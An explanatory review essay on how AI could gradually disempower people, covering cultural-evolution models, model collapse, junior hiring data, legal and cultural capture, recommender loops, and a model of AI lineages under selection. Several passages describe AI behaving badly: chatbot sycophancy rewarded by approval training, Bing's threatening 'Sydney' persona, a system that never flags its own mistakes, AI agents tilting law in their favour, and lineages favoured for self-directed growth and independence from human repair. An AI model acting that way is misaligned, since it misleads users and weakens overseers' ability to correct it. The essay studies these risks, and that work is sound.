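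Zhong and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each kind of use, each starting with 10% of the population using AI. People could adopt someone else's way of using AI, and were more likely to do so if that person was more skilled. Populations that used AI as a replacement had higher typical skill at first, but those that used it as support overtook them after 18 generations. A generation could mean a yearly intake of trainees or a human lifetime, so 18 generations does not correspond to a specific number of years.

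When both kinds of use competed within one well-mixed population, replacing use always won because it gave a greater benefit in each generation, even though it slowed everyone's progress. Premise 1 can therefore hold for a habit that damages people's shared knowledge.

Narrower variation matters less for difficult skills in small populations, where copying errors are the bigger problem. With the same percentage reductions, the 100 people who were losing 1.82 per generation would lose 0.91 with replacing use and 0.68 with supporting use. AI might therefore help a small community keep a difficult craft for longer.

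### Why group boundaries matter

A habit that is at a disadvantage within every group can still spread if groups that have it do better than groups that don't. Members of less successful groups may imitate more successful ones, or successful groups may take over others. Researchers often use this process, called cultural group selection, to explain how habits that harm the individual, such as altruism, could survive.

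Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began with no AI use, one with 10% supporting use and one with 10% replacing use. People learned skills only within their own group, but they could copy how people in other groups used AI. In one run, 85% of the encounters in which people could copy AI use were reserved for members of the same group, and supporting use eventually spread to all three groups. With no boundaries between groups, replacing use took over. Across 100 runs, supporting use reliably became dominant only when more than 90% of these encounters were reserved for members of the same group.

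The boundaries must be this strong because replacing use has the advantage in every generation, while the benefit of variation builds up slowly. If people can easily copy outsiders, replacing use spreads into the supporting group before that group's extra progress shows. An organisation that has to match a rival's speed this year may not last long enough to benefit from its more varied staff.

Boundaries also slow progress, as the Tasmanian case suggests. If 1,000 people using AI in a supporting way split into three groups that learn separately, their progress under Henrich's formula falls from 2.76 to 2.23 per generation. That is still well above the 1.37 for replacing use, but splitting into many very small groups would reduce progress more.

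This result shows that group selection could protect supporting use, but not that it is likely to, because Zhong and colleagues deliberately chose values for which supporting use could be better in the long run. They also suggest that AI might let people learn and experiment so much faster that culture reaches a very high level before it stalls.

### Evidence that AI narrows variety

Short experiments support the assumption that AI reduces variety. In an online experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found that ChatGPT reduced the diversity of ideas in brainstorming, and Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) reported that language models made people's creative ideas more similar.

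The design of the tool seems to affect diversity. Wan and Kalman (2025) reported that AI systems with different personas increased the collective diversity of people's ideas. Developers can also make a model's word choices less predictable by raising a setting called temperature, but Zhong and colleagues note that the output still tends to be more clustered than human writing.

This evidence does not establish that AI slows cumulative culture. The experiments measure variety within a single round, but α and β in the model must be estimated over many rounds of learning. Variety also matters less in routine planning decisions than in fiction.

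Researchers will also find it harder to observe what culture would be like without AI. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that the AI tools researchers use to describe culture now also help produce it, which makes culture's future harder to predict.

### Training AI on AI's output

A similar narrowing happens inside AI systems through model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety that occurs when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Rare knowledge is lost first, because a word or fact that appears only once in the training text may be missing from the next model's output by chance.

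Le measured this with a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training only on predecessors' output, the training text contained a fifth of the original rare words. When 30% of each generation's text came from Darwin, it contained three quarters of them.

Another experiment tested whether models would repeat facts that had stopped being true. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small language model on sentences about them.

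| Training text and setting | Right city | Outdated city |
|---|---|---|
| All new text, no one moves | 55% | 0% |
| 30% new text, no one moves | 19% | 0% |
| 30% new text, 40% of people move each generation | 12% | 8% |

In these runs, each generation started from the same original model. When each generation instead started from the previous generation's model, the model named the right city for 65% of people if nobody moved. If 40% moved each generation, it named the right city for 28% and a city where the person used to live for 21%.

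Filtering can make the problem worse. In another experiment, keeping only the half of the output that the model rated most likely left 5% of rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57%. A filter that favors typical-sounding text removes unusual but correct information.

These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 125 million parameters. Developers also have ways to avoid collapse. In the Darwin experiment, keeping all the earlier training text preserved every rare word. But old text doesn't cover recent changes, so keeping it is better at preventing knowledge from being lost than from becoming outdated.

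*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines how collapse would affect the people using AI. In the model, people work in pairs and share the benefits. Each person can do their part, do nothing, or hand their part to AI, which takes less effort than doing it themselves. AI is as good as a person when hardly anyone uses it and gets steadily worse as use spreads, much as crowding lowers the value of AI-assisted work in the skill models.

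For example, suppose that doing the work oneself takes 2 units of effort and using AI takes 1.5. Two people who both do the work themselves each receive a benefit of 4.5, or 2.5 after subtracting effort. If full adoption would lower the benefit of AI work by 2, the population settles with half its members using AI, and everyone nets 2.25. At that point, using AI saves a person 0.5 in effort and lowers her own benefit by 0.5. It also lowers her partner's benefit by 0.5, which she has no reason to take into account.

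Baumann and colleagues prove that, in this model, introducing AI always makes people worse off if they would have done the work without it and collapse is severe enough that some still do it by hand. Their examples include journalism, fiction and scientific research. For work that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, AI makes people better off even if it gets worse with use. If collapse is mild and people would have done the work anyway, AI helps as long as the effort it saves is worth more than the lost quality.

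Habit can carry AI use over to tasks where it does harm. When Baumann and colleagues required people to work the same way on two tasks, people who used AI for tedious work also used it for work where it did damage. Over a wide range, more tedious work increased the overall loss, even though AI was good for the tedious work itself.

The theorem compares uncontrolled AI use with no AI use. In the example, people would earn the most on average if about an eighth of them used AI. They would average 2.53, slightly more than they earned without it. So the argument supports limits on AI use better than a ban. It also depends heavily on the assumption that AI work is never better than human work.

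### When AI makes discoveries of its own

Most of these results assume that AI can only pass on what people have found. In 2026, AI systems made original discoveries in mathematics, so the assumption is already false for some kinds of knowledge.

Collins and colleagues included a version in which the AI system could learn directly from the world. When it learned successfully with few resources, the population's understanding rose substantially, whether or not people checked its answers. When it learned with few resources but often drew the wrong conclusion, understanding fell unless people were already checking.

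If an AI system can learn independently of people, Rogers' paradox disappears, and so does the need for people to keep finding things out. Suppose finding something out gives a person a net benefit of 0.7, after subtracting 0.3 for the effort, and an AI system is right 90% of the time through its own research. Asking the AI gives an average benefit of 0.9, so eventually everyone asks. They are better off than in the original model, where everyone ended up with 0.7. But in that model, AI became less accurate when too few people found things out, which gave people a reason to start again. They have no such reason when the AI does its own research.

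The theorem about welfare also no longer applies if AI work is better than human work, and progress need not slow if AI adds enough new variation to replace what people stop producing. Zhong and colleagues expect AI to help most where the goal is well defined, and see more long-term risk in open-ended fields where progress means finding new directions. Deciding what a town should look like, for example, is much more open-ended than proving a stated theorem, where a computer can check the proof.

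Human agency is probably weaker when AI systems make discoveries on their own, even though people know more. Developers whose AI systems depend on people's discoveries have a reason to keep those people working, and independent discovery weakens that reason. Easy, independent checks, such as proof-checking software, would still let people judge the results, but they would not restore the bargaining power people had from supplying the knowledge.

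People would be better off if they could learn the discoveries and use them without the machine. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can, with 1,155 participants. Their work belongs to the study of "machine culture", which treats machines as participants in cultural evolution. Players chose ten moves through a network of rewards and losses. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards later.

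The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had already learned the strategy by trial and error. Later players picked someone from the previous generation to learn from. They saw each candidate's score but not which candidates were machines.

Only one of the 600 players in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it from them, and in nine it lasted through all four later generations, which had no machines. Between 30% and 50% of players in those generations could also describe it in words. The other six lost it, even though the task took minutes to learn and the scores showed which strategy was better.

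Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last among people if it is hard for them to find, possible for them to learn and clearly better than what they were doing. The game of Go meets these conditions, and human players improved after the AI system AlphaGo showed them unfamiliar strategies. Biologists could use the protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, but by 2025 it had not given them a comparable new intuition, and they still needed it to make each new prediction.

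## How competition changes norms and institutions

The models so far have mostly followed individuals who copy one another. But the planning office as an organisation, rather than any individual planner, decided to stop hiring trainees. Organisations also differ, copy each other and fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe selection among organisations, which has its own conditions, when they say that firms and governments that keep people in every role will lose ground to rivals that do not.

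### What selection among organisations requires

*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) described a firm's abilities as a set of routines, or settled ways of doing things such as hiring, pricing or checking a draft. Employees can carry out a routine without being able to write all of it down, so routines tend to persist and rivals copy them imperfectly. Firms look for better routines when results disappoint them, and the market rewards some routines more than others.

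Selection among organisations requires that their routines differ, that these routines persist or other organisations copy them, and that an organisation's growth or survival depends on its routines. Organisational ecology, a branch of sociology, studies the last requirement by examining the conditions under which organisations form, grow and close. A firm's founding date matters because organisations often keep features of their founding period long after conditions have changed.

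A routine can also spread without selection. Suppose half of 100 equally large architecture firms train juniors, and ten years later only 30% of the remaining firms do.

| What happened | Firms that train | Firms that do not | Share that train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: 30 firms that train close, and 3 that do not | 20 | 47 | 30% |
| Imitation: 20 firms stop training after watching rivals profit | 30 | 70 | 30% |
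| Policy: the government ends a subsidy and 20 firms stop training | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Chance can also change how common a practice is on a small scale, an effect biologists call drift. If two of a town's four firms train juniors and one of those two closes because its owner retires, the share of firms that train juniors drops from 50% to 33%.

These cases differ in how easily people could reverse them. The government could restore the subsidy, and firms that stopped training last year could resume because they still employ people who know how. Selection is harder to reverse because the firms that wanted to keep training no longer exist. The argument that rivals will displace anyone who holds out depends on selection in this strict sense.

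Selection of this kind is also slow. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary thinking about strategy, notes that organisations take time to form and fail. AI systems change within months, so most firms will probably change their routines several times before competition puts many of them out of business. Selection hardly applies to a council, since no rival can take over its planning decisions. Councils and other public bodies change mostly through imitation and policy.

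### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to mean that people influence the economy both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and so would the spending that gives firms a reason to serve people. Besides gaining speed, firms that switch to AI can copy a system for the cost of the computing, while a skilled person takes years to train. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people, but they have few similar obligations for AI. Legislators could remove this last advantage because it comes from the law.

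Rising wages would be weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, and labour's share of income is a better guide. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

An idea could spread through a culture because AI systems reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. People who opt out may be at a disadvantage, much as people who go to court without a lawyer are now. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can make more elaborate work and reach more people than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

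Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops, and that police and soldiers can refuse orders. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and AI could replace the police and soldiers who might refuse. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain existing law. Not all the oil states that inspired this argument fit it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also kept taxing its citizens.

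| Area | Human influence at risk | Evidence that would count against the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages and spending | AI does much more of the work, but labour's share of income holds steady or people keep control of investment as owners |
| Culture | Making, choosing and passing on ideas | AI output is plentiful, but people mostly read, watch and repeat what other people made |
| State | Taxes, votes and officials who can refuse | Governments that get more of their revenue from AI respond to voters as much as before |

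### How a loss in one area could spread

The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to do the same. Their point that remedies can shift the burden from one area to another also applies to culture and politics. A government that polices AI-generated culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the government makes it more vulnerable to whoever shapes voters' opinions.

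How much this matters depends on how strongly the three areas are linked. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence by 10 points in each area, and each point lost in one area causes a further loss of k points in each of the other two. The total loss in each area is then 10/(1 − 2k). With k at 0.1 it is 12.5 points, with k at 0.3 it is 25, and with k at 0.5 or above the losses continue until no influence is left. If a loss in one area instead provokes people to defend the others, k is negative, and at −0.2 the total is only about 7 points. So losses can reinforce each other without leading to collapse. Nobody has estimated k or established whether it is positive or negative.

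*Why do we need social singularity?* gives one reason the direction of the effect is hard to predict, which is that people act on their expectations. For example, depositors who wrongly believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expecting AI to end junior jobs could hasten their loss, through the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or it could lead unions and voters to defend those jobs.

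*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates a world with far more capable AI, where institutions cut human deliberation because they treat it as inefficient. In the simulation, the decline in people's capacity to govern becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. No data on real governments support these figures.

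### Whether firms hire and train juniors

Junior hiring is the workplace norm with the best data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

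As in the planning office, firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young people did worse in jobs that depend on written, standardised knowledge, while experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice and mentoring. Firms may therefore still want workers with this practical knowledge while giving newcomers fewer chances to acquire it.

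Critics offer other explanations, including interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and remote work (Fortune, 2026). *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a paper about software engineers, points out that conditions in exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they reply that it remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. They add that young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and that the results become sensitive to the choice of method once they allow for each firm's overall hiring.

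A general hiring slowdown can also look like a shift away from hiring young workers. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people aged 22–25, a quarter of them turn 26 each year, and firms normally hire 250 replacements. If hiring halves, the group shrinks by 12.5% in a year, even though firms haven't singled out young workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports the argument that this kind of effect explains some of the estimated losses. It could explain the gap between occupations only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations.

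Several studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, was no higher than in earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. It also cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

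Some of these findings are compatible. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer and now works in a shop is employed, so she doesn't appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures. For premise 2, the number of people entering a profession matters more than the number out of work. But such cases can't reconcile all the findings, because one study of American survey data also found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations.

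A study of American CVs and job adverts found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that had adopted AI, mostly through slower hiring. This shows that firms changed their own routines, but it is not yet evidence of selection among firms. For that, researchers would need to show that firms without juniors grew at the expense of firms that kept them. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that hiring fell most for graduates of middle-ranking universities and did not fall for those from the top or the bottom, so firms do not seem to have abandoned junior staff altogether.

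What counts as an entry-level job may be changing too. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) collects figures showing that American entry-level job adverts in May 2026 were down 7.5% from a year earlier, while senior adverts had risen. People with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group, so newcomers now often compete with people who learned the work before AI.

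A smaller intake could still produce enough experts if each person learned faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced workers, apparently by spreading the habits of the best staff. Such gains would help the planning office only if its novices could also learn to judge a draft without the assistant.

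### Due care, speed and exams

The legal test for negligence is what a reasonable person would have done, and that standard can move as habits change. If most architects used AI to check for fire risks, an architect who missed a risk without it might look careless. Working without AI would then expose a firm to liability, even if its customers preferred unaided work. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers an extreme version in which AI systems write rules that require more precautions than any human could take.

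Current practice also puts pressure on people against relying on AI. Some American federal judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and in October 2025 judges admitted using it after others had exposed made-up material in rulings. This embarrassed the judges, who still had a duty to check the material. A court ruling that held a professional liable for declining to use AI would be much better evidence that the standard of due care had begun to favour relying on it.

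Competition can change how fast firms are expected to work, even if no rule requires it. Suppose two architecture firms each answer enquiries in ten days and share 100 clients equally. One starts using AI, answers in two days and attracts 70 of the clients. The other follows, and they return to 50 each, but neither can go back to ten days alone without losing clients. The change has some value, because clients get faster answers. If customers or regulators began to penalise a pace that had satisfied them before AI, even for work where speed made no difference to the result, that would be stronger evidence of lost human influence than response times, which are poor evidence by themselves.

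Employers also put pressure on schools. *The Capability Transfer* reports that 35% of American entry-level job adverts in 2026 required AI skills. Colleges can teach AI-assisted work and still examine students without AI, so this demand does not in itself show that unaided exams are disappearing. But the exams protect unaided skill only if employers care about the results. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites an analysis of about 11 million British job adverts from 2018 to 2024, in which demand for AI roles grew by 21% while mentions of a degree requirement for those roles fell by 15%. AI roles are a small and unusual part of the labour market, and employers may have wanted proof of skill other than a degree. If the pattern spread to professions such as planning, a college that kept strict unaided exams would have less influence over who got the jobs.

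### Memetic capture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas because people use their values to notice what they are losing. A person can tell when they can't find work, but may not feel that anything is wrong when their values have shifted. In the process Sahoo calls memetic capture, AI systems displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise this.

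Sahoo's main example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes threatening personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. People could then easily get models from other companies to behave the same way. Sahoo describes this as a cultural strain that the AI training loop spread without human help, but people posted the conversations, and Kulveit and colleagues note that companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this behaviour. The people who saw Sydney recognised the problem and acted on it, which is the opposite of capture as Sahoo defines it.

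Sahoo's other precedent is social media. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms shifted elections and eroded trust, but the two works it cites are from 2014, too early to establish what happened over the rest of the decade.

The claim that capture hides itself is also hard to test, because both complaints and silence could seem to fit it. Sahoo partly addresses this by proposing an index of human influence over culture, a weighted average of four scores: how much of people's attention to culture goes to human work, how much of its distribution people oversee, how much social time people spend with other people instead of AI, and how varied AI output is compared with human output. Researchers could observe falls in the first three, which makes part of the claim testable.

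The fourth can mislead because it divides the variety of AI output by the variety of human output, with a maximum of 1. If human culture has a variety of 4 and AI output a variety of 2, the score is 0.5. If human culture then narrows to 2, the score rises to 1, although culture has become poorer. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline would need adjusting if it shrank. The index also measures participation more directly than influence. A reader who spends an evening with an AI-written novel lowers the index, even if she chose the novel freely and would stop reading if she disliked it.

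### Laws that suit AI agents

Kolt makes a similar argument about law. AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, could come to use contracts and courts, and to write, interpret and enforce the rules that apply to them. An agent that drafted financial regulations could make them more lenient towards transactions by AI agents. Since most agents would run on a few companies' models, the same bias could appear in both a statute and the court judgment that interprets it. Kolt uses the term "legal disempowerment" for the risk that people lose their agency in a legal system that has adapted to AI.

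Kolt compares this to the history of corporations. Once the law recognised companies as legal persons, some became powerful enough to shape the law for their own ends. Some scholars now propose giving AI agents rights to make contracts and own property, because they think trade would benefit both sides and make people safer. Kolt warns that such rights could help agents obtain rules that harm people.

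AI already drafts some rules. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it intended to use AI in writing national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Anthropic lists several Claude models as authors on the document that guides Claude's behaviour. In each case, though, people asked for the draft and could reject it. AI agents also lack the legal standing to bring a case in their own name.

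These examples show that AI helps to produce law, but legal disempowerment requires law to change in AI's favour at people's expense. Researchers could look for such a change by giving people comparable legal problems under older statutes and AI-drafted ones, and measuring how often they work out their rights correctly without AI. If people did as well or better with the AI-drafted statutes, that would be evidence against such a change. Kolt accepts that AI might make law more consistent, and a clear AI draft could be easier to follow than one written by a tired official.

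### Where competition favours people

Organisations also compete for trust, and they suffer when they make mistakes. A hospital that can name the doctor responsible may attract more patients than one that cannot, and voters may reject a tax that no elected person will defend. Much of legal theory bases the authority of law on its human origins. These pressures could favour organisations that keep people involved.

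How far liability rules protect human judgement depends on whether human involvement makes a difference that others can see. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 1% of decisions, each mistake costs the firm 20,000 pounds, and a human check costs 100 pounds. If the check reduces mistakes to 0.2%, it saves an average of 160 pounds per decision, which is more than it costs, so the firm keeps it. If the checker gets out of practice and only reduces mistakes to 0.7%, the check saves just 60 pounds, and the firm has reason to drop it. The protection from liability therefore weakens as human skill fades.

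Organisations avoid that calculation when the law requires a human decision-maker, but people may then do nothing except sign, as in the planning office. Customers and courts that want more than a signature have to reward organisations for checks that catch errors, perhaps by publishing how often staff overrule the AI system and how often they were right.

### What ordinary economics explains

Ordinary economics can explain most of this section without evolutionary terms. For example, suppose training a junior costs a firm 60 and makes the trainee worth an extra 100 in later years, but half of all trainees leave for rivals before the firm benefits. The firm gets back 50 on average. Before AI, trainees also did routine work worth 30 while they learned, which raised the return to 80 and made training profitable. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, the firm no longer gets that 30 and stops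 training, although the skill is still worth 100 to the profession. Economists call the benefit that goes to rivals an externality, and a shared training fund is one common remedy.

The two architecture firms are in an arms race, in which each makes the other worse off. A planning office that can't go back to hand drafting faces switching costs, because it would have to find teachers and would miss deadlines while people learned. Path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones, explains why two similar offices might end up with different arrangements. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson complains that many researchers write of organisations' "evolution" or "co-evolution" without making clear what they mean. The same is true of some writing on AI. Kolt, for instance, uses "coevolution" to mean that law and AI agents influence each other, but doesn't specify which laws compete or what makes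 one spread.

When competition works quickly, the choice of theory may not matter. *Special Issue Introduction* explains that, under the right conditions, selection leads to the same results as firms deliberately maximising profit. The theories' predictions differ when adjustment is slow. Suppose the price of AI rose so much that training juniors became profitable again, even after the cost of finding teachers. A profit-maximising firm would start hiring trainees. Firms that behave as Nelson and Winter describe might go without them for years, because routines persist and managers look for new ones only when results disappoint them. After a sharp and lasting rise in AI prices, economists could compare the two theories by counting how many firms that had stopped training resumed it once it was profitable.

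## How human choices shape the AI systems that spread

People also shape the AI systems they adapt to. The planning office has rearranged itself around its AI system, but the council decides whether to renew the contract, and the developer decides which version to build on next. A lineage is a family of AI systems that share a design or training recipe, which each version passes to the next. If most customers keep one system and drop another, the first system's lineage continues and the second's ends.

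Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet the same three conditions for evolution as habits do. Firms adapt them to different jobs, developers reuse designs and training data, and customers prefer some products to others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome won users with features such as tabs and video, while Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so the winning design spread even to a rival. Scholars dispute whether designed products evolve, but people's choices clearly affect which ones become common.

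### How choices become training data

Users also shape AI systems without meaning to. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in recommenders, the systems that suggest videos, products, routes or people to follow. A company trains the recommender on people's choices, the recommender influences their next choices, and the company trains it on those too. A recommender reaches far more people than a librarian or friend who makes recommendations. It also records how people respond, and companies can retrain it with little human oversight.

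This loop can amplify its own mistakes. In a simulation of predictive policing that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, officers went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. They discovered more crime in those districts because they were there to see it, and their reports led the software to send them back. Eventually the simulated pattern of crime looked nothing like the historical record. The researchers who built the simulation proposed a small correction that made the software less likely to send officers back to a district as their own reports came in.

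The loop can also hurt a group even when each member chooses sensibly. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. This traffic then changed the travel times the apps used for their next recommendations.

Most studies measure how recommendation algorithms affect users, but not how users' reactions change the algorithms. For example, an experiment on Twitter compared users who saw posts in reverse chronological order with users who saw a personalised timeline, and found that the personalised timeline amplified political messages, especially from mainstream right-wing parties. To study both effects, researchers would need to know what a platform recommended, how people responded and how the company retrained the system on those responses, but platforms rarely release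 such data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) adds that existing results often contradict each other because researchers use different data and methods.

Users supply the data, but the company decides whether to train the system for clicks, sales or something else. Pedreschi and colleagues ask who owns the "means of recommendation", and argue that a few large companies currently tune these systems for profit. They think the same loop could produce good results if its owners aimed at shared goals. Users therefore influence the system indirectly, perhaps without knowing it.

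### Why approval can favour flattery

Developers also train chatbots directly on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on such preferences rewards sycophancy even if no developer wants it.

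Loss of skill could make this worse. Suppose the council is choosing between a system that makes 5 mistakes in 100 drafts and flags each one, and a system that makes 10 and never flags anything. Planners send back every flagged draft. Experienced planners also catch every unflagged mistake, but planners who are out of practice catch only 2 in 10.

| System | Mistakes per 100 drafts | Drafts that experienced planners accept | Drafts that out-of-practice planners accept |
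|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about its mistakes | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Never expresses doubt | 10 | 90 | 98 |

If the council buys the system whose drafts its planners accept most often, whether it gets the better system depends on whether its planners are experienced or out of practice. A developer that trains on accepted drafts can be misled in the same way. This gives premise 3 a second mechanism, because people who lose skill also become worse at selecting AI systems. The example does not show how often flattery distorts users' judgement in practice, and a council that later lost appeals over bad decisions would have a reason to switch systems.

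### A lineage that needs rescuing

Lo and Zhao, who work on financial economics at MIT, ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though helping slows their own growth. Their model, published in November 2026, starts from the fact that a lineage runs as many copies. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, a copy does one of two things. It can provide a service to people, which uses up a fraction c of the resources that would have paid for more copies, or it can put everything into making more copies. Lo and Zhao call these actions aligned and self-directed. (In the skill models c stood for crowding, but here it is the cost of helping people.)

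Copies in a lineage share software, data and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once, which happens with probability p in each cycle. Afterwards the copies need restoring, and people prefer to restore those that helped them. They restore a helpful copy with probability s, called the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore only helpful copies, and at s = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

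Suppose four lineages each start with 100 copies. A self-directed copy turns into 1.1 copies in each normal cycle, and helping reduces that number by 5%. After 49 normal cycles there is a failure, and people restore every helpful copy and no others.

| Share of copies that help people | Copies before the failure | Copies after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,700 | 0 |
| 10% | 8,300 | 830 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,600 |
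| All | 860 | 860 |

A lineage of AI systems that never helps people grows fastest until a failure wipes it out. Helping people slows a lineage's growth but protects it from such a failure, so the lineage that does best in the long run helps people somewhat, but less than it could. This can happen without any AI system thinking about its survival.

### The share that selection favours

When restoration is all that people provide, and s is above 0.5, selection favours a lineage in which this share of copies helps people:

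f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Here h_H is people's capacity to restore copies after a failure, and h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore its own. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, every copy helps.

The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping is expensive. The second subtracts for the restoration that people give to self-directed copies by mistake, since a lineage gets that without helping anyone. The third subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself. With a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.05, the results are:

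| Conditions | Calculation | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect targeting, no self-restoration | 0.02/0.05 | 0.40 |
| 90% accuracy, no self-restoration | 0.40 − 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 90% accuracy, self-restoration at a fifth of human capacity | 0.40 − 0.12 − 0.25 | 0.03 |

With these numbers, selection favours no help at all once targeting accuracy falls to about 78%, even if the lineage cannot restore itself. Planners who can no longer judge a draft could easily target less accurately than that.

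A lineage can also become less dependent on people just by growing. If people's total capacity for repairs is fixed, doubling the number of copies halves the human help available to each. At 90% accuracy, if a lineage's own repair capacity starts at a tenth of people's, this doubling would cut its helpful share from 15.5% to about 3%, without any improvement in technology. If the lineage can instead put resources into its own backup systems, the change is sudden. Once a unit of resources saves more copies through backup than through helping people, selection favours putting nothing into helping people.

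Rewards in normal times are much more effective than rescue alone. People could also give some copies extra resources in each normal cycle, choosing them as accurately as they choose which copies to rescue. In the example with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of what a self-directed copy earns is then enough for selection to favour a lineage in which every copy helps. Ordinary customers may already provide a reward of this size by paying for services they like. But these payments have this effect only if they go to systems that really help customers, and flattery may lead customers to pay for systems that don't.

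The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that copies act independently. Copies of the same system may all behave alike, and then having some of them help can't protect the lineage. Lo and Zhao give a formula for the extreme case, in which all copies do the same thing in each cycle. In the example, 90% accuracy would then produce no help at all, and people would need to be about 93% accurate for selection to favour helping.

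### Why people may stop rewarding good systems

Telling good AI systems from bad ones takes work, and everyone benefits from it. Suppose 1,000 planning offices use the same few systems. Checking the systems properly costs an office 1,000 pounds a year, and each office's checks lead to improvements worth 5 pounds to every office. If all the offices check, each spends 1,000 pounds and gains 5,000. But an office that stops checking saves 1,000 pounds and loses only 5, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

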